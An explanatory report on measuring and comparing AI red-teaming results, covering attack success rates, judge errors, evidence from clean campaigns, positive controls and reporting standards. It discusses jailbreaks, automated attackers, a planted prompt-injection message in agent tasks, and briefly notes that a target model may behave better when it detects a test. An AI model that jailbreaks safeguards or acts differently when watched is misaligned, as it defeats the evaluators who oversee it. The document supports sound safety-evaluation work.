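Tava's runs differed even with the same random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. The first two conditions shared a seed and had the same setup until the target's first update, after round 2. By then, the two attackers already differed clearly in diversity, at 91.5% and 107.4%. Small rounding differences on parallel hardware commonly cause runs to diverge like this, and training can magnify them.

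Tava also had records from three earlier runs with different seeds. Their diversity had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points over the first two rounds, 7 points over rounds 9 to 20, and 3 points over the last four. By these figures, the 40-point gap between the first two conditions at round 12 is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real even though each condition had only one run. The remaining 3-point gap at round 24 could easily be due to chance.

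The three earlier runs ended with similar overall diversity but a different mix of attacks. The same type of attack became common in all three, rising from about 7% or 8% at the start to 74%, 62% and 41%. A laboratory that retrained its attacker from scratch could therefore get one with about the same variety but a different mix of attacks, which makes it a new tester for the purpose of comparing results.

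How much this matters for GPT-Red is unknown. OpenAI ran the finished model three times on ten data-theft tasks and reported the range of results alongside those of GPT-5.5. GPT-Red made about as much progress as GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks and more on the hard ones. All three runs used the same trained attacker, so they don't measure how much a second GPT-Red would differ from the first. Within each run, the attacker also carried lessons from one task to the next, so the order in which it chose the tasks could affect the result, as it can with people.

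### What another laboratory could repeat

Some parts of an automated exercise are much easier to repeat than those of a human one. Researchers can publish the code, the settings and the seed, and Feffer and colleagues include all three in their supplementary material, along with the 45 sets of instructions. Researchers can also record exactly how many queries the attacker made, whereas Anthropic had to estimate its bounty testers' hours from logs and a survey. Seeds help reproduce simple random choices even if they don't fix an attacker's text. When Tava reanalyzed the earlier runs, the seed reproduced the program's selection of attacks for training in all 67 rounds where it had to choose.

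The attacker itself may be harder to obtain. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private because releasing it would give real attackers a powerful tool, so outsiders can't repeat its tests. The company also plans to train stronger versions. If it reports only the newest attacker's success rate on each new model, a rising rate could mean a better attacker or a more vulnerable model. OpenAI can tell which by saving the old attacker and running both versions on the same model, which isn't possible with a human tester who has spent a year learning.

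The instructions are easy to repeat if the organizers publish them. If publishing them would be unsafe, Feffer and colleagues recommend describing them by features such as length, examples and definitions of harm. Another laboratory could then write similar instructions, though even small differences might change the success rate.

Repeating an exercise with the same attacker also repeats its blind spots. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks. If it finds few weaknesses in those areas, running it again with a new seed would add little reassurance. Using a different attacker, or a person with different ideas, for the next thousand attempts would be more useful.

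## When results can be compared across models, laboratories and releases

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that before readers set two red-team percentages side by side, as they usually do, they should check that the percentages estimate comparable quantities. It would be a mistake, for example, to judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate, however many patients took part. The researchers found comparisons just as mismatched in well-known papers on jailbreaking.

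In their account, the quantity that an attack success rate measures depends on the attackers' goals, resources, information and constraints, the criterion for success, and how researchers combine several tries at one goal. Two success rates are comparable if a difference between their quantities would support the conclusion being drawn, and if each exercise measures its own quantity accurately. The 2024 workshop abstract *Red Teaming*, an early form of the argument, drew the broader conclusion that people generally shouldn't compare attack success rates across time, settings or systems.

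Chouldechova and colleagues mostly discuss automated attack methods, but human testers fit naturally among the conditions. A success rate then estimates how often testers of a certain kind would succeed with certain instructions, pay and time. If a developer doesn't describe its testers, readers don't know what the rate estimates, even if the number of attempts is large.

### The number of tries and the judge's errors

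One study compared two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the researchers drew 392 replies to each request and judged the most promising one. For the other, they drew a single reply. A request that has a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the number of tries may explain much of the gap.

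No simple formula can correct for this, because the chance of success varies from request to request. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B complies with every request 20% of the time. With one try per request, the success rate is 20% for both. After 49 tries at each request, A has complied at least once with 20% of them, and B with almost all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they repeated part of the study. Under most settings, about 20% of single tries worked, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose as they made the model's replies more random.

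A judge's mistakes can also create a difference where none exists:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes the judge catches + (1 − true rate) × share of failures the judge wrongly passes

In another of the paper's examples, the true attack success rate is 50% on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference. The paper cites a real case in which judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made that mistake with other models.

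A developer can calculate the true rate from the score if it measures both kinds of error for each model, for example by having people check a sample of replies. For the system that scored 46%, the true rate is (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16), or 50%.

Small judging errors matter most for robust models. If a judge catches every successful attack but also counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, a model with a true attack success rate of 0.5% will score about 1.5%, and two-thirds of the recorded successes will be false. The error rate can also depend on the attack. Some attacks make a model produce confused text that automated judges tend to misclassify as compliance, so a tester who favors these attacks will seem more skilled than they are.

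The goals may also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test set. Complying with one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, but seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

### What it means when nobody breaks a model

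Developers often report that testers failed to find a serious jailbreak. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a result should change a reader's mind. The answer depends on two probabilities: the chance that the testers would break an unsafe model (*q*₁) and the chance that they would break an acceptably safe one (*q*₀). After *n* independent campaigns without a success:

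evidence of safety, in bits = *n* × log₂[(1 − *q*₀) ÷ (1 − *q*₁)]

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that the model is safe. If testers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one campaign in which they fail to break the model gives 3.17 bits and multiplies the odds by nine. A reader who first put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50% would now put it at 10%. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 harmless responses to give as much evidence that the model responds harmfully to 0.05% of prompts rather than 0.1%.

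If testers would break 90% of unsafe models and also 90% of safe ones, their failure to break a model is no evidence that it is safe, because they are equally likely to fail against either kind. A high success rate is therefore not enough to make testers a good test of safety. They must also succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones.

A clean result is very hard to interpret when the testers' skill hasn't been measured. Suppose experts would break 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while novices would break 5% and 1%. The table shows the evidence, in bits, from clean campaigns by experts, by novices, and by a group that is equally likely to be all experts or all novices.

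| Testers | One clean campaign | Five clean campaigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known experts | 2.2 | 10.8 |
| Known novices | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Unknown | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Five clean campaigns by known experts give five times as much evidence as one. But if the developer hasn't measured the testers' skill, the last four add almost nothing, because each campaign that finds nothing makes it more likely that the testers are novices.

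Kaur also warns against counting each message as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign. An independent repetition starts from scratch with a different person or, for an automated attacker, a different random seed. By this standard, the thousands of hours that testers spent on Claude Fable 5 before its launch could amount to many trials or only a few.

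The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need the odds to shift a hundredfold, which takes three clean campaigns that each provide 3.17 bits of evidence.

### Testing the testers

A developer can measure how likely its testers are to break an unsafe model by having them attack a reference model known to be vulnerable, under the same conditions as the real target. Kaur calls this a positive control, and writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

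A few successes against a reference model don't show that testers can break it reliably. If they succeed in three campaigns out of three, their true success rate could still be as low as 37% (at 95% confidence). Ten out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%.

The reference model should be strong enough that not everyone can break it, because otherwise the control can't distinguish experts from novices. Its weakness should also resemble the one the developer fears in the new model, since people who are good at getting around a chemistry filter may be poor at hijacking an agent. Kaur adds that if the real target behaves better when it detects a test, success on the reference model will make the testers seem more effective than they are.

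Estimating how often the testers would break an acceptably safe model is harder, because someone must first establish that the model is acceptably safe. An upper limit on that rate is enough for a cautious estimate of the evidence a campaign provides. If testers break 90% of unsafe models and no more than 30% of safe ones, a campaign that fails to break a model gives at least 2.8 bits of evidence that it is safe.

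Anthropic's 2026 study of its filters includes something close to a positive control. Testers got past the rebuilt 2025 design on all eight questions four times, so at least some of them could break a filter of this general kind. That makes it more impressive that nobody did the same against the production-grade filter. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic had reported that the same people attacked both filters, and had kept the questions and rewards the same.

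### Models in one exercise

Models are easiest to compare within a single exercise, where the judge, the tasks and the period are usually the same. OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy test also used the same testers across systems, so its results support the claim that training made the tested attacks harder. In Gray Swan's prompt injection arena, contestants chose their own targets, so only large gaps are convincing, such as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

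A result may not apply more widely even when there is no variation between testers. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection planted one fixed hidden message in the material that several AI agents read. It used the same software for every model and ran 949 attacks per model on one set of tasks and 560 on the other.

| Model | Attack success, first set | Attack success, second set | Tasks completed without an attack, second set |
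| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 4.6% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.7% |

Beam and Muse Glimmer look equally robust on the first set of tasks, but attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded almost five times as often on the second. Reflection points out that Nemotron's low rates are partly misleading, because an agent that completes few tasks for its user will also complete few for an attacker. DeepSeek's zeros show only that it resisted this one message, and someone who adapted the attack to the model might do much better.

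Giving every model the same adaptive attacker doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Reflection also hired Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker. For prompt injection, Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models, and Reflection advises caution when comparing the results across models. An attacker trained against one company's models may be more effective against them than against other companies' models.

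### Laboratories with different testers

When two laboratories use different testers, the earlier cases give almost no basis for comparing the laboratories' success rates. In Erdem's experiment with four AI attackers and one server, the strongest attacker's odds of success were 17 times the weakest's. If two laboratories' testers differed that much, and the weaker group's attacks on a model succeeded 2% of the time, the stronger group's would succeed 26% of the time. Published success rates of 2% at one company and 10% at another could then easily come from equally robust models. Professional human teams may differ less than those four attackers did, but laboratories don't publish the results that would show whether they do.

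The goals and settings also often differ. Beyer and colleagues note that developers forbid different things, so the same reply can count as a failure at one company but be acceptable at another. They recommend that shared test sets include only content that most developers consider harmful. They also found that one attack succeeded 77% of the time with the settings the model's developer recommended, but 47% without the system message.

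Total effort is no easier to compare, because hours of computing can't be converted into hours of human work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, while Reflection reports 1,500 hours of outside red teaming for Beam.

The strongest comparisons between laboratories come from outsiders who test several companies' models themselves, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard. If the models were equally robust, FAR.AI's methods would have to suit some of them vastly better than others to produce the leaderboard's hundredfold gap in estimated jailbreak cost. In a developer's own comparisons, it also matters who produced each number. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public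 leaderboards.

The most direct way to measure how much results depend on the tester would be for several independent groups to attack the same frozen model with the same goals, judge and budget. Testing of Anthropic's two-stage filter came partway to this, as experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks that bounty participants had not. But the experts' automated tools may explain some of the difference.

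Reflection had several groups attack Beam, but they tested different versions from its development as well as the final one. The company also trained Beam on failures from earlier rounds, so a later group would have faced a harder target.

### Successive releases

Developers more often compare a new model with their own previous one. The forbidden content and the judge usually stay more or less the same, but the testers have had more practice by then. The developer may also have trained the new model on attacks that worked against the old one.

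OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

How much this proves depends on where the attacks came from. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each complies with a random 8.5% of attacks. If 36 of every 100 attacks are in the set because they had already beaten the older model, the older model will comply with 41% of the set and the newer one with 8.5%. These figures match OpenAI's, even though the newer model is no more robust. The example is extreme, since an attack that beats one model is usually more likely than average to beat its successor. Choosing attacks without regard to how either model responded would avoid this problem.

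Old attacks are still useful for checking a specific fix. Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, after the dispute over it, with a new filter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that this filter blocks the jailbreak technique behind the US export controls in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed this particular vulnerability, but much weaker evidence of how long the same researchers would need to find another.

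If testers have gained experience since the previous model and their new attacks succeed less often, the new model is probably harder to break, unless the best testers have left or their experience doesn't apply to the new model's defenses. A higher success rate is ambiguous because the testers may have improved.

OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) that it tested the model against both jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and its latest automated attackers. If those attackers also succeeded less often against GPT-6 Astra than their predecessors did against GPT-5.6 Sol, that would be better evidence of progress than the results from the older jailbreaks, provided that OpenAI hadn't trained the new model on the latest attackers' methods.

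### What developers report about their testers

To judge these comparisons, readers need to know how many testers took part, how the developer chose them, how long they worked, how many had attacked the previous model, and what each achieved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* provides some of this. Two outside vendors, Handshake and Mercor, supplied 1,000 and 500 hours of red teaming across 13 categories of harm, or about 115 hours per category if they divided the time evenly. Reflection's staff made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, with help from automated attackers in some categories.

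Reflection doesn't say how many human testers there were, how it or its vendors selected them, or what results each tester got. If the 96 hours are working hours, they could be twelve people working for a day or one person working for twelve days. Twelve people would probably try a wider range of ideas, but one person would have more time to develop a difficult attack. The report also gives no success rate for the human testing, which at least prevents a misleading comparison. Beam is Reflection's first open model, so there was no earlier release to compare it with.

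OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes its human testers as experts and outsiders who used diverse approaches, and states that its safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release. More intensive testing makes a clean result more reassuring, but it makes the number of jailbreaks found a poor measure of progress, because a developer that doubles its testing may find more problems even if the new model is safer.

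The summary of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 doesn't say who looked for critical-severity jailbreaks or for how long, although the card covers robustness testing in more detail later. According to the card, external evaluators may test different versions of the model, some with safety training and some without, so the reader of any external result needs to know which version the testers attacked.

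Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers suggests that basic counts are often missing. Across all nine, only one harm rate came with the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to tell how far the trials depended on one another.

Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude 2, an early model, that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But the company sampled five replies to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the share of bad replies is unknown. It could range from 0.2%, if each of the four prompts produced one bad reply, to 1.2%, if all five replies to each were bad.

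### Shared testers and anchors

The most reliable way to compare two models is to have the same people attack both in a crossed design. Within one company, this mostly takes planning. It is harder between companies because models come out at different times, and a tester who has just broken one company's unreleased model may be bound to keep the details secret. An outside organization with its own testers can avoid some of these problems, but they will still learn between releases.

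Anchors are more practical. An anchor is a tester group, task or reference model that stays the same across exercises and puts their results on one scale. For example, two laboratories with different testers could both test the same reference model.

| | Success against the reference model | Success against the laboratory's own model | Reduction in the odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory A | 30% | 10% | 3.9-fold |
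| Laboratory B | 60% | 20% | 6-fold |

Laboratory B's published rate is twice A's, but its testers are much stronger. Compared with the reference model, B's model reduces testers' odds of success more than A's does. If the two groups of testers differ only in overall skill, as the Rasch model assumes, A's testers would have succeeded against B's model about 7% of the time.

This correction requires a lot of data. If ten testers at each laboratory made 50 attempts on each model, the margin of error from chance alone would be about as large as the difference between the 3.9-fold and 6-fold reductions. The margin would be wider if some testers did unusually well against particular models. Anchors can correct for large differences in skill, but ranking two models of nearly equal strength would require much larger groups of testers.

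The reference model has to stay the same. Companies update hosted models, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT after HackAPrompt, so a model with published weights is a safer choice because anyone can keep an exact copy. But people share attacks on well-known models, which makes even an unchanged reference easier to break. Organizers could keep a second reference model private, or they could introduce a new one and have testers attack both the old and new models for a while to link the two scales.

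A saved automated attacker can be run unchanged on different models to compare them, but it becomes less useful if developers train their models against it, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

### Results for each tester

A developer could publish a table that lists each tester by an anonymous number, with their attempts and successes on each model, without revealing how any attack worked. Outsiders could then calculate how much the result depends on a few people, estimate the effective sample size, and compare the models using only the people who attacked both. Adding each person's start date and whether they had tested the previous release would show whether experience might explain a change in results. In a very small team, colleagues might recognize one another from these details, so the developer might need to group some of the details.

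Kaur proposes a longer template for reporting clean results. It covers the unit of a trial, the exact counts, the number of replies per prompt, the effective sample size, and the testers' success rates against unsafe and safe models. Most of these would improve current reports, though the success rate against safe models will often be a guess. Reports on human red teaming also need the number of testers, how the developer selected them and how many were returning, but the template has no separate entries for these.

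### Fixed budgets

Organizers can also give every tester the same number of attempts or hours. This prevents one model from looking worse just because people spent longer on it, but it doesn't make testers equally skilled. A limit on attempts favors testers who think carefully about each one, while a limit on hours favors those with automated tools.

Results are more informative when they show success after several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan's test of Beam gave Shade up to 200 attempts per scenario and measured both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios Shade broke at least once. In several areas, including cybersecurity and influence operations, individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade broke most scenarios. Reporting only one of these measures would have made the model look either very robust or very weak.

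Testers can also check their results by using the same budget to repeat the plain request without a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues did this on a Llama 2 model, their success rate was 83%, close to the 88% of the best of 17 published jailbreak methods. Most of the methods had scored below 60%, though with a different judge. A tester with no skill could repeat a plain request, so only a higher success rate than repetition achieves is evidence of skill.

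### Red teaming to find flaws

One objection is that comparability is the wrong goal, since red teaming exists to find problems before attackers do. A working jailbreak is worth fixing whether an expert or a lucky beginner found it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that aims to show a failure is possible or to discover dangers nobody had thought of, because it doesn't need to produce a measurement.

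Kaur's analysis supports the same distinction. A reproduced failure is very strong evidence that a model can produce a harmful output, and no number of clean results can rule that out. But the failure is weak evidence about how often the model does so. One harmful reply to 520 prompts favors a harm rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five.

The reply holds for the list of flaws that testers give a developer's engineers, but not for public claims that a model is more robust than its predecessor or that nobody found a serious jailbreak, because readers use those claims to judge how safe the model is.

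Testers are better at finding flaws when they share discoveries and follow surprises, but measurement requires them to work separately on fixed goals. A developer could do both by having testers work alone on the new model and a reference model for the first few days, then letting them collaborate freely. The measurement would take some of the experts' scarce time, and for a minor update a company might reasonably use all of it to find flaws.
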